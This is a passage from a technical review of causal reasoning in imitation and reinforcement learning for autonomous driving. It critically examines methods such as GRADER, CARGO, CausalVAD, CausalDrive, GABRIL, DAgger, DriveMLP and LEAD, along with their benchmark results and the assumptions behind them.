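*Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents GRADER, a method that learns the causal graph and the policy together. In the paper's example, a robot has to put objects in given places. During training the hexagon is always pink and the box is always blue, but at test time the colours are swapped. A robot that had learned to recognise the objects by colour would pick up the wrong one.

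GRADER repeats three steps:

1. It plans actions towards a goal with its current model of the world, carries them out, and stores what happened.
2. It runs a statistical test for each possible arrow from a variable or action at one step to a variable at the next.
3. It retrains the model, predicting each variable only from the variables with an arrow into it.

Every arrow points forward in time, so few tests are needed. With three variables and one action, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible arrows, which take 12 tests to check, even though they can form 2^12 = 4,096 different graphs.

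Ding and colleagues argue that the steps improve one another. Random actions seldom reach the later stages of a long task, so they provide little evidence about the arrows that matter there. A better policy reaches those stages more often, the new data improve the graph, and the better graph improves the policy. Ding and colleagues prove that the method identifies the unique correct graph, but the proof assumes perfect independence tests, ideal intervention data, and measurements of all common causes. The last assumption would fail if a driver responded to a tail light that the data did not record.

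In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) study automated cars that learn to cooperate as traffic joins a motorway from a slip road. In their graph, an arrow from one automated car to another means that the first car's action influences what the second does next.

To test for an arrow from car A to car B, CARGO uses a network to predict B's next action given what A actually did, and again for each of the five actions A could have taken. If the prediction for A's actual action differs enough from the average over all five, A seems to influence B. Two cars may also slow down at the same moment because of the same queue, so CARGO estimates a hidden "shared context" from recent history and holds it fixed while varying A's action. It repeats the comparison for 64 plausible versions of the context and keeps the arrow only with at least 80% confidence that the influence is strong enough. These comparisons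 take place inside the learned model, so they count as interventions only if the estimated context captures everything that affects both cars.

Teng and colleagues checked this with three simulated cars whose true graph was known to be A → B → C. B copied A's current action with probability ρ, and C copied B's with the same probability. All three also followed a hidden shared preference 60% of the time, which made their actions correlate even where the graph had no arrow.

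When cars influenced one another on a fifth of their actions (ρ = 0.20), CARGO found both true arrows and reported each false one at most 1% of the time. With ρ = 0.15, it almost always found the true arrows, but it reported a false arrow from A to C in 29% of cases and one from C to B in 19%. With ρ = 0.10, it found the true arrows in 95% and 91% of cases and reported the same two false ones in 68% and 57%. A version that ignored the shared context often reported all four false arrows. The correction for hidden causes therefore works at ρ = 0.20 but not at ρ = 0.10. One likely reason is that CARGO judges each influence relative to the average over all pairs, so the threshold falls when every influence is weak.

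This experiment is valuable because few experiments on driving policies include a known true graph. It is also very simple, since one hidden preference stays constant throughout each drive and the cars choose among five actions without regard to the road.

The table shows the main driving results as the percentage of runs in which every car from the slip road merged and the percentage in which a crash occurred. In the middle column, CARGO treats every car as if it influenced every other. MAPPO is the standard multi-agent algorithm that CARGO builds on.

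| Traffic | CARGO, merged / crashed | Without the learned graph | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0 / 2.0 | 57.7 / 5.3 | 78.7 / 10.7 |
| Medium | 50.7 / 2.7 | 23.0 / 16.0 | 48.3 / 13.3 |
| High | 31.0 / 4.7 | 14.3 / 5.7 | 12.3 / 11.0 |

CARGO performs much worse without its graph, but the drop overstates what the graph adds to an ordinary learning system. In low and medium traffic, CARGO without its graph completes fewer merges than plain MAPPO. Other parts of CARGO use the graph to divide rewards and blame among the cars, and these parts seem to harm performance when the graph is wrong. In medium traffic, the complete system hardly improves on MAPPO's share of successful merges but cuts crashes by four fifths.

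The graph shapes the training, but the finished policies do not use it when they drive, so it cannot help a car work out which influences have changed on an unfamiliar road. All the tests used the same simulated slip road, with at most ten vehicles.

### The danger of testing wrong hypotheses

Searching for the right graph requires trying wrong ones. In the three-input example, half of the masks leave out the pedestrian. If the search began with 20 drives under random masks, the policy would be unable to react to pedestrians in about ten of them, so no responsible company would run the search on a public road.

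de Haan and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They note that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained learner gets into, and suggest searching by returns instead of by expert queries. This protects the expert, but the learner still has to drive the car into those situations to obtain the returns.

Running the candidate policies silently while a human drives would be safe, but this open-loop test would miss the shortcut, because the dashboard light would still show the human's braking. Some interventions are also safe. An engineer can edit a recorded scene so that the dashboard light is on and the road is clear, show it to a driver in a laboratory, and ask whether they would brake. Because the edit sets the light directly, P(A | do(light on)) describes the driver's answer. This method works only for features that someone has thought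 of and can edit convincingly. The engineer can also vary a real scene on a test track, using dummies as pedestrians, but only for a limited number of situations.

Most of the search would therefore have to take place in a simulator, where collisions do no harm. The trials then reveal the causal structure of the simulator, which may differ from that of the road. CARGO's simulated human drivers follow two standard formulas, one for keeping their distance and one for changing lanes, with 5% random variation. If real drivers also make room when a merging car signals early, but the formulas leave this out, the simulated drivers will ignore the signal in every trial. The search will then find that signalling has no effect on other drivers, which is true only in the simulator.

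## Building partial causal knowledge into end-to-end driving networks

A search over masks needs a list of inputs to keep or drop, but a camera-based planner receives only pixels. Nobody can draw a complete causal graph of a street either, though engineers can still say which of the planner's high-level components, such as the scene, its context, the ego status and the plan, should influence which others.

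The third position is based on this coarse knowledge. Engineers can use it to decide what each part of a network receives, what it trains on and which correlations to distrust, though they can't use it to prove that imitation will succeed. The method needs no trial drives or answers from an expert, so it can run entirely on recordings that companies already have.

### A graph of the planner's own parts

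*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from VAD, a planner that represents each road user and each piece of the map as a vector, called a query. The paper's graph follows the information through the network. Camera images produce a bird's-eye view B, which produces object queries O and map queries M. O and M produce agent queries A, which describe how other road users will move. The ego vehicle's plan E depends on A and M.

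They identify three kinds of confounding in this graph:

- Some things tend to appear together. Pedestrians often accompany pushchairs, so the network may recognise a pedestrian by the pushchair instead of by the person.
- Objects and map share an origin in B. The network may therefore confuse a vehicle's reaction to other road users with the effect of the road layout.
- The inputs to the plan are correlated. If other cars brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down at junctions, then brake at an empty one or react late to a braking car elsewhere.

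The arrows describe computations inside the network rather than events on the road, so the graph has no node for a hidden cause such as frost that made a driver slow down.

The last two items are also not confounding in the strict sense. The part of the network that predicts motion receives M as an input, which blocks the path O ← B → M → A. The same holds for the plan. The problem is that the data contain few empty junctions. With enough recordings of every combination, ordinary training would learn the right effects. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* attributes most such failures to this shortage of data. The *CausalVAD* supplement moves closer to this explanation, since it no longer treats the bird's-eye view itself as a confounder and instead targets statistical habits, such as expecting every car in a straight lane to go straight.

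### From the backdoor formula to a subtraction

The backdoor formula averages over the values of the confounder, here the driving context, but the recordings have no labels for it. Tang and colleagues therefore build a substitute from the queries of a trained VAD. They run the network once over the training set, collect its queries and group similar ones into ten clusters for objects, three for the map and six for agents. These numbers match the ten object classes and three map classes in nuScenes and the six possible motions that such planners typically predict for each agent. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, and the 19 prototypes form a "confounder dictionary", which stays frozen while the team trains a new network from scratch.

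Two assumptions turn the formula into something a network can compute. One is that context adds a fixed amount to the score the network gives each possible answer:

score(S, z) ≈ c(S) + b(z),

where S is the input, z the context, c(S) the part that S itself justifies and b(z) the bias from the context. The other is that averaging the scores and then converting them to probabilities gives nearly the same result as averaging the probabilities. Together they give

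P(Y | do(S)) ≈ softmax(c(S) + E[b(z)]),

where softmax is the standard conversion from scores to probabilities and E is the average over all contexts.

Suppose a roadside post has a score of −1 for "pedestrian" from its appearance alone, and a nearby pushchair adds 2. An ordinary network gives a 73% probability that the post beside the pushchair is a pedestrian. If 10% of scenes contain pushchairs, the exact backdoor formula lowers this to 31.5% and the approximation lowers it to 31.0%.

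CausalVAD, however, subtracts the entire bias, which gives 27%. The supplement's derivation is inconsistent because it assigns the same expression, c(S) + E[b(z)], to both the ordinary network and the backdoor formula, which would mean the ordinary network needs no correction.

A different correction would repair the derivation. An ordinary network learns c(S) + E[b(z) | S], where the second term averages b(z) over only the contexts that tend to accompany the input. The right correction subtracts this average and adds the average over all contexts. CausalVAD's module for classifying objects nearly does this, because it compares each query with the prototypes and estimates a bias specific to that query. The average over all contexts is the same for every input, so the classifier can learn it as a constant.

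A second module cleans the queries before they reach the prediction and planning stages. From the prototypes of one kind, it reconstructs the part of a query that they can account for, then subtracts it:

cleaned query = query − gate × reconstructed part.

The gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each element. The module removes map-like content from the agent queries and agent-like content from the map queries. In the supplement's example, a bus cuts in from the next lane, but its query resembles the straight-lane prototype because most vehicles there go straight. Subtracting the straight-lane component makes the bus's sideways motion easier to detect. The repaired derivation covers scores, not the internal vectors that this module changes, so the backdoor formula is only an analogy here.

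### Turns, simulators and stronger planners

In the open-loop test on nuScenes, the average distance between predicted and driven path fell from 0.74 metres for VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD, to 0.54 for CausalVAD. The collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. ORION, a planner that includes a vision-language model, has a lower distance error of 0.34 metres in Tang and colleagues' own table, although they claim the lowest error of all the methods they compare for CausalVAD. ORION collides more often, at 0.37%, while BridgeAD and SparseDrive collide slightly less often than CausalVAD.

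About three quarters of nuScenes is straight driving. VAD-tiny's error was 1.07 metres on turns and 0.75 on straight roads, a gap of 0.32 metres. CausalVAD's error was 0.69 metres on turns and 0.55 on straight roads, a gap of 0.14 metres. These figures are only approximate, because each planner's overall error is lower than its error on either kind of road, which is impossible if all three averages use the same scenes and method.

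The team also ran the planner, trained only on nuScenes, on NAVSIM and in the closed-loop Bench2Drive simulator.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | 80.5 | 42.73 | 14.18% |
| VAD | 81.2 | 44.35 | 16.91% |
| CausalVAD | 87.2 | 49.83 | 19.42% |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | not reported | not reported |
| DriveMoE | not reported | 74.22 | 48.64% |

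CausalVAD improves on its baseline on every measure, but it still fails four out of five drives in closed-loop testing. DriveMoE, which uses no causal graph in this comparison, succeeds two and a half times as often. Tang and colleagues attribute that gap to DriveMoE being optimised specifically for closed-loop driving.

### A separate route for ego status

A simpler form of causal knowledge is the suspicion that one input offers a shortcut. VAD adds the ego vehicle's motion to the bird's-eye view early, so every later stage can use it. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaptiveAD to prevent this. One branch plans from a bird's-eye view computed without ego status, another plans mainly from the car's motion, and a third module combines the two using features of the scene.

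In the open-loop test, the split alone raised the planning error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres but reduced collisions from 0.22% to 0.15%. Without ego status, the moving objects in the scene branch became blurred, so the team trained that branch to imitate the other branch's features. They acknowledge that this may leak ego status back into the scene branch, but expect little leakage because the imitation concentrates on the regions around other road users. With the imitation training and two further additions, the error fell to 0.47 metres and collisions to 0.12%.

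The CausalVAD and AdaptiveAD teams both gave their planners false speeds. The table shows the average error in metres, followed by the collision rate in per cent. The baselines are VAD-tiny for CausalVAD and VAD for AdaptiveAD.

| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.47 / 0.12 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 / 0.99 | 2.84 / 0.29 | 3.05 / 0.63 | 2.41 / 0.25 |
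| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 / 1.67 | 3.26 / 0.88 | 3.22 / 1.05 | 2.74 / 0.76 |
| Zero | 6.94 / 4.02 | 4.80 / 1.20 | 5.54 / 2.18 | 4.08 / 1.13 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 / 11.62 | 6.01 / 5.19 | 14.93 / 6.26 | 5.06 / 4.86 |

CausalVAD has lower errors than VAD-tiny in every row, but it also starts from a lower error. Halving the speed multiplies VAD-tiny's error by 5.1 and CausalVAD's by 5.3, and setting it to zero multiplies the errors by 9.4 and 8.9. CausalVAD's error grows much less in proportion only at 100 m/s, which no car in the data approaches. CausalVAD's plan therefore still depends heavily on the reported speed. According to the supplement, VAD-tiny has no ego-status inputs, so the false speed presumably reaches it through the bird's-eye view.

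Some of this dependence on speed is legitimate. A car at 50 km/h will be about 14 metres further on after a second whatever the traffic does, and a planner that treats the car as stationary cannot predict its position correctly. The test measures total reliance on speed, so it cannot show how much comes from the shortcut and how much from the physics of the car's motion.

AdaptiveAD uses neither prototypes nor a backdoor formula, but it matches or beats CausalVAD in nearly every cell. It also scores 86.4 on NAVSIM and 49.47 on Bench2Drive, within a point of CausalVAD on both. The comparison is loose because the systems have different baselines and AdaptiveAD is slower, but it gives little reason to think that CausalVAD's more elaborate causal method produces the robustness.

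### When the confounder is a learned stand-in

The *CausalVAD* supplement calls its formula a "tractable approximation of backdoor adjustment" and says that it is not a rigorous proof of identifiability. The effect of an intervention is identifiable if the recordings and the graph together determine it. The backdoor formula guarantees this when the confounder is recorded. Replacing the confounder with a cluster label removes the guarantee, and the estimated effect can then even have the wrong sign.

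Suppose nobody recorded the rain at the pedestrian crossing from the first section, but an image cluster labelled "dark scene" matches it on the same share of wet and dry approaches, either 80% or 95%. Adjusting for the cluster instead of the rain gives these overrun rates.

| Adjusted for | Slow approach | Fast approach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Cluster that is right 80% of the time | 3.1% | 2.7% |
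| Cluster that is right 95% of the time | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Rain itself | 1.8% | 5.6% |

A planner using the 80% cluster would still rate driving fast as safer. With the 95% cluster, it would correctly rate driving slowly as safer but underestimate the difference. Without a record of the rain, the engineer cannot tell which cluster the network has found.

CausalVAD's clusters might also have nothing to do with the confounder. They group the queries of an ordinary VAD by similarity, and similar queries can share a true cause of braking as easily as a misleading one. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *CADET* that such methods have no external criterion for telling the two apart. CausalVAD's training doesn't provide one either, because it keeps VAD's original loss, which rewards agreement with the recorded drive. The gate therefore learns to make whatever subtractions improve predictions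 of the expert. A shortcut that holds throughout the recordings also improves those predictions, so the network can set the gate to zero and keep the shortcut without increasing the loss.

Tang and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They freeze the dictionary because training might otherwise shrink the prototypes to nothing, leaving nothing to subtract. But the gate and the other weights that determine how much to subtract remain trainable, so training could still reduce the subtraction to nothing.

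Tang and colleagues have a reasonable practical reply, which is that no planner records every confounder, so requiring measured confounders would rule out the formula altogether. The 95% row shows that an imperfect stand-in can still help. The modules add 4.7 million parameters to a network of 119 million and 6 milliseconds to each plan. The modules improved both SparseDrive and VAD, and object detection got slightly better, so the subtraction doesn't seem to discard much that the network needs. Tang and colleagues also argue that hiding ego status at random, as dropout does, removes useful speed information along with the shortcut, whereas their module can be selective.

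These results support using the modules, but they do not establish that the gains come from removing confounders. Doubling or halving the dictionary's size changed the error by at most 0.04 metres, and the choice of clustering algorithm made little difference. The reported experiments do not include a dictionary of random vectors, which would keep the extra parameters but remove any information about context. If that version performed as well, the causal explanation would be hard to defend.

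Another test added noise to the queries. At the highest noise level in the agent queries, collision rates rose from 0.44% to 1.87% for VAD-tiny and from 0.11% to 0.38% for CausalVAD. The supplement presents this as proof that the module removes spurious links. However, other road users are a real cause of braking, so a planner that gave them less weight would also be less affected by this noise. A more informative experiment would add a known shortcut to the training data, remove it at test time and compare the two planners.

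### Separating the route from the traffic

*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu et al., 2026) puts causal knowledge into the training targets instead of the network's internal vectors. It starts from the observation that a recorded path can have more than one explanation. For example, a driver preparing to turn left and an aggressive driver who intends to go straight may make the same lane change over a few seconds. A planner that copies the path has no direct evidence of which explanation is correct.

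CausalDrive assumes that the route command, the map and the ego state fix the intended path, and that other road users affect only how the driver carries it out:

(route, map, ego state) → intended path

(intended path, other road users) → driven path

The intended path approximates what the car would do if an intervention removed all other road users and changed nothing else. A program computes this path for every training scene without using the expert's future path. The program picks the lane that best fits the car's position, heading and route, extends it through connected lanes, and draws a smooth curve from the car to the lane's centre. It then sets a speed profile based on the current speed, the speed limit, traffic rules and the bends, and marks eight points over four seconds.

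One network learns to predict the intended path, and a second learns the difference between that path and the expert's. The second is a diffusion model, which generates outputs by gradually removing random noise. Its samples represent different responses to traffic, such as following, yielding or overtaking. A ranker trained on the benchmark's own scores then chooses among the resulting plans. Wei and colleagues added these parts to DiffusionDrive one at a time and tested each version on NAVSIM's first edition.

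| Version | Overall score | Time-to-collision score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Intended path only | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| With the response to traffic | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| With the ranker | 91.2 | 95.9 |

The second row shows that the intended path does not account for other road users, so a car following it gets too close to them. The causal split accounts for 1.8 points of the final gain and the ranker for 1.3. The complete system ties with DiffusionDriveV2 at 91.2 and beats it 89.5 to 87.5 on NAVSIM's second edition.

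CausalDrive's lead was larger, 82.3 to 72.4, in scenes where the expert departed far from the intended path. Wei and colleagues selected these "challenging" scenes by the same quantity that CausalDrive learns to predict, which may favour their method. CausalDrive also outperformed both DiffusionDrive planners when trained on less data, and its lead over the newer one narrowed as the data grew. This fits the idea that the assumption supplies knowledge a planner would otherwise have to learn from recordings.

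The assumption would be false in several ordinary scenes where other road users change where the car is going. A queue may fill the exit lane, so that the driver takes the next exit. A police officer may wave traffic into a side street, or an ambulance may make the driver pull onto the verge. CausalDrive must then treat the new destination as a style of driving towards the old one.

A less visible problem lies in the ego state. Suppose the ego vehicle has slowed to 20 km/h behind a tractor. The intended path starts from that speed, so it still contains the tractor's influence:

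tractor → ego vehicle's current speed → intended path

The calculation therefore describes a road from which the tractor has just vanished, rather than one where it never appeared. This may be the more useful case for a four-second plan, but it means that traffic still influences the intended path, contrary to what the two-line graph suggests.

False assumptions need not ruin the plan, because CausalDrive doesn't enforce its graph strictly. The second network receives the map and the ego state as well as the other road users, and it can correct any part of the intended path. This helps the planner handle the queue at the exit, but it also lets the second network use ego status as a shortcut. NAVSIM is a limited test of the split because its traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle.

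### Gaze, named objects and misleading icons

Drivers also reveal something about their reasons by where they look. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the eye movements of people driving in CARLA and used them to train a camera-based policy. Their program draws a bright spot at each point the driver looked at, with fainter, wider spots for moments shortly before and after. The training loss is

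cloning error + λ × difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map.

The activity map shows which parts of the image activate the network strongly, and λ sets how closely the map must match the driver's gaze. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker once it is trained.

The theory behind GABRIL assumes that changing a misleading feature does not change where the expert looks, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people get distracted. A policy may also need things the expert never looked at. In Kumor and colleagues' horn example, the learner has no microphone and needs the side views to compensate, but following the expert's gaze could remove those views.

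Using 71 minutes of driving on ten tasks, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% in new weather and lighting. The team trained only one model per method, so some of this improvement may be luck. Codevilla and colleagues showed that results can vary with the random seed.

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. Given sample frames from a drive, the model describes the task and lists objects that might appear. A detector then finds and tracks these objects. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the model selects those that matter for the expert's action. Training penalises the policy for responding strongly to other parts of the image.

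The model receives the expert's action as an input when it makes this selection. If the driver braked because of a noise and a pedestrian happened to be nearby, the model may well select the pedestrian, which is a plausible explanation but not one established by intervention. Gong and colleagues also identify a weakness in when the model assesses importance. It does so only when an object appears or disappears, so a pedestrian classed as unimportant on the pavement is still classed that way after stepping onto the crossing.

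The team drew icons along the top of the CARLA images to test directly for causal confusion. A red circle stood for the brake light, and arrows showed the previous steering and throttle. Each cell in the table gives AutoFocus-IL's average driving score, out of 100, over 20 drives.

| Routes | Without icons | With icons |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 62.4 | 44.7 |
| New | 30.2 | 26.8 |

Behaviour cloning scored 47.8 and 12.2 on the same routes without icons. AutoFocus-IL led the best gaze-based method by only about two points without icons, less than the standard error of its own score. With icons present, it remained ahead of behaviour cloning and all the gaze-based methods, but its score on the training routes fell by more than a quarter, whereas a policy that ignored the icons would have lost nothing. On new routes, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

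The icons are also easy for this kind of method to handle, because they sit in a fixed strip away from the road, where a map of important regions can exclude them without hiding anything else. Such a map cannot exclude the ego vehicle's speed in the same way, because a policy that sees several frames can infer speed from the motion of the whole image, including the pedestrian it is supposed to watch. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL is not designed for this form of confusion, in which a policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action.

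## Training in closed loop without a causal graph

CausalVAD, CausalDrive and GABRIL learn from recordings, where the policy isn't penalised for shortcuts such as repeating the expert's last action. Supporters of the least demanding position want the policy to drive while it learns. Its mistakes then enter the training data, and a shortcut that worked only because the expert was driving stops predicting the right action.

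Letting the policy drive is an intervention on the action. It removes every arrow from the expert's reasons to the action, including arrows from causes nobody recorded. The engineer doesn't need to know which arrows these are, and so doesn't have to draw the causal graph when interaction supplies the interventions.

### DAgger, round by round

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, which works as follows:

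1. The expert drives, and the program stores each state with the expert's action.
2. The program trains a policy on everything stored so far.
3. The new policy drives, and the expert gives the correct action for each state the policy reaches.
4. The program adds these answers to the stored data and returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the program keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

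In early rounds the expert can also take control for a share of the steps, because a poor policy may otherwise mostly visit states that a better policy would never reach. This share must shrink towards zero.

The dashboard brake light shows how the added data can break a shortcut. Suppose the policy has two inputs, the light and a hazard detector that is wrong on 5% of frames. The table gives the share of steps on which the expert brakes, first in the 1,000 recorded steps and then after the policy has driven for one round and added 1,000 more.

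| Light | Detector | Recordings only | After one added round |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Hazard | 99% | 99% |
| On | Clear | 32% | 32% |
| Off | Hazard | 18% | 54% |
| Off | Clear | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A policy that picks the likelier action from the recordings brakes only when the light is on and the detector reports a hazard. It agrees with the expert on 98.5% of recorded steps. On the road, the light is off at first, so the car never brakes and the light never comes on. The added round therefore contains 1,000 steps with the light off, and the expert says to brake on the 100 with a hazard. This raises the figure in the third row above 50%, so the retrained policy brakes whenever the detector reports a hazard, without anyone having to suspect the light.

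The repair depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector were wrong on 6% of frames, the policy would need a second such round. At 10%, no number of rounds would be enough, because half of all detections would be false alarms. DAgger's guarantee has the same limit, because its ε is the lowest error that any available policy can achieve on the collected states, which stays high if the inputs contain too little information about what the expert responds to.

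Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which a human expert steered a kart around a track floating in space. Extra laps by the expert did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policy reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them.

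### Hidden context and latching

In both games the expert's answers were a good guide to what the learner should do, but this is less clear when the expert knows something the learner can't observe. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner with a memory can sometimes work out the missing information during an episode. The paper compares on-policy methods, which train on situations the learner's own actions produce, with off-policy methods, which train only on the expert's recordings.

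An off-policy learner is prone to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, because it treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. As a result, the learner keeps repeating its first action, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. They study it in a version of the same gambling task, where one of five arms is correct and a noisy signal after each pull indicates whether the choice was right.

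Their formulas show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the expert picks the correct arm 90% of the time and each wrong arm 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong on 20% of pulls. A learner picks arm 3, a wrong arm, at random. If it counts this as an expert's choice, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is correct, relative to any other arm, by 0.9/0.025 = 36. A negative signal divides those odds by only 0.8/0.2 = 4, so each failed pull multiplies them by nine. If the signal were wrong on only 1% of pulls, a negative result would divide the odds by 99, and the learner would soon give up arm 3. The behaviour changes at an error rate between 2% and 3%.

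Swamy and colleagues found such abrupt changes in simulation. After 2,000 steps, the off-policy learner matched the expert for some combinations of error rates, but for others it stayed with its first arm and was right in only one episode in five. It tolerated a wider range of signal noise when the expert made more mistakes, because a fallible expert's choices are weaker evidence of which arm is correct. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. The first pull in its training data is random, so it gains nothing by repeating that pull.

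The general theorem says that the gap between the on-policy learner's average reward and the expert's goes to zero as the episode gets longer. For off-policy methods the bound adds up the errors made along the way, and Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems early mistakes do keep the learner below the expert for good. The positive result depends on several conditions:

- The hidden context stays fixed throughout the episode, or the history at least comes to reveal what matters about it.
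- The set of available policies includes one that matches the expert once the context is clear.
- The learner can recover from its early mistakes.
- The episode is long enough for those mistakes to become a small part of the average.

Frost on the road fits the first condition, because it usually lasts for the whole trip and wheel slip reveals it. But it may violate the third condition if the car leaves the road at the first bend. A horn that sounds once and leaves no trace in the video violates the first, because the policy cannot infer it from past observations, however many it remembers. The theorem therefore does not contradict the impossibility results of Zhang, Kumor and their colleagues, which cover hidden causes of this kind.

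*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) points out that this setting also requires the expert to see every cause hidden from the learner. This excludes gusts of wind that disturb the expert's steering without the expert's knowledge.

The evidence beyond the gambling task is weaker. Swamy and colleagues trained two simulated robots to run at a target speed that the expert knew from the start. One learner saw only whether its speed was above or below the target, and the other received the target at step 200. A five-step memory lowered the rewards of behaviour cloning. It did not sharply lower those of DAgger, and it eventually improved DAgger's predictions of the expert's actions. They ran each method four times. The results show that on-policy training makes memory safer to use, but they do not show that memory recovers everything the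 expert knew.

### Why ego status helps DriveMLP

*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct driving evidence. The paper uses nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. DriveMLP is a small network that receives lists of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and obstacles instead of camera images, and outputs steering and acceleration.

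The network learns in a simulator that replays recorded drives. It controls the ego vehicle, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. At each step it receives the reward

r = 0.7 × exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 × exp(−|Δv| / 4),

where δ is the distance between the car and the expert's recorded position at that moment, κ is how far the expert moved in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. Dividing by κ allows larger position errors at higher speeds. If the expert moved one metre and the car is three metres away and 4 m/s too slow, the reward is 0.37, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

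The episode ends with a penalty if the car leaves the drivable area, hits something or goes more than twice as fast as the expert. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, then adjusts the network to earn more reward over the next few seconds. As in DAgger, the policy gets feedback in states that its own actions produced, but the recorded path replaces the expert's answers, so no expert has to be available.

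Canevaro and colleagues trained networks with and without ego status, which here means the car's velocity, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. The table shows closed-loop scores out of 100 on nuPlan's Val14 test set, where the other traffic replays its recorded movements.

| Network and training | Without ego status | With ego status |
|---|---|---|
| DriveMLP, behaviour cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
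| Transformer, behaviour cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| DriveMLP, closed-loop reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

A network trained by behavioural cloning can reduce its training error by continuing whatever the car is doing, because the recorded motion results from the expert's earlier actions. In closed-loop training, the motion results from the network's own actions, so if the car is going too fast, continuing at that speed takes it further from the expert's path and lowers the reward.

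Speed is still a useful input once the shortcut no longer helps. Stopping within 20 metres takes a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² from 10 m/s but 5.6 m/s² from 15 m/s. A network that receives only the current scene, without the car's speed, cannot determine which deceleration is needed. This explains how the same input can harm the first network and help the third, although Canevaro and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. They did not test it directly by changing the speed while keeping the scene fixed.

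The table also shows that the shortcut is only part of the problem. Without ego status, closed-loop training still raised DriveMLP's score by 23.9 points, probably because the network practised recovering from its own errors. The 1.3-point drop in the first row is weak evidence, since a different random seed might reverse it. The transformer's 6.5-point drop is stronger evidence, and Canevaro and colleagues cite a loss of about ten points for Diffusion Planner, another model trained on recordings.

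Letting the policy act during training is not sufficient either, because it also needs reliable feedback about its mistakes. Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network with AIRL, an adversarial method that learns its reward while the policy drives. It scored 51.74, slightly below behaviour cloning, but in traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle it scored 58.74 against behaviour cloning's 32.36. They found AIRL unstable at this scale.

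DriveMLP also handled disturbances better than Diffusion Planner. With substantial random noise added to the steering and acceleration commands, DriveMLP kept a score above 82 in reactive traffic, while Diffusion Planner's score fell to nearly 40. Diffusion Planner had trained on artificially displaced starting positions, much as ChauffeurNet did. Such displacements follow a fixed pattern, whereas a policy that drives during training keeps encountering situations caused by its current weaknesses.

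### Hiding information from the expert

Closed-loop training cannot reveal a hazard that the learner's sensors miss. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by redesigning the program that provides the demonstrations. The learner still trains by behaviour cloning.

Suppose an expert program in the CARLA simulator brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. From the learner's viewpoint, the graph contains

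expert's action ← hidden pedestrian → outcome.

The pedestrian is a confounder that no available input can block, so the learner may associate the braking with the van or something else in the image. Tagor and colleagues draw the general case the same way. A variable that only the expert observes becomes an unobserved confounder when the graph shows the learner's view.

Nguyen and colleagues remove the arrow into the action by removing the pedestrian from the expert's inputs:

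expert's action ← visible traffic → outcome ← hidden pedestrian.

The hidden pedestrian can still affect the outcome but no longer affects the expert's choice, so it is not a confounder. If the learner can extract the visible traffic from its sensors, conditioning on that traffic blocks the remaining backdoor path, and ordinary behaviour cloning has an admissible set of inputs. The engineer has changed the causal structure that produces the data instead of searching for an adjustment set in the original structure.

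The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users that the learner could not see on camera, given the weather and time of day, and responds only to traffic lights within the camera's view. The learner is not given posted speed limits, so the expert drives no faster than the surrounding traffic, even where the limit allows it. The expert still has exact measurements of what it sees, an advantage over a learner with noisy sensors. To reduce this advantage, it slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across their path.

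Nguyen and colleagues first changed only the demonstrations, keeping the network and the amount of data the same. They then changed how the network uses its target points, the coordinates that mark where to go next. The table gives CARLA driving scores out of 100, averaged over three training runs for the learned policies. Routes are about two kilometres long in Longest6 v2 and about 150 metres long in Bench2Drive.

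| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert's demonstrations | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| LEAD demonstrations | 34.1 | 84.9 |
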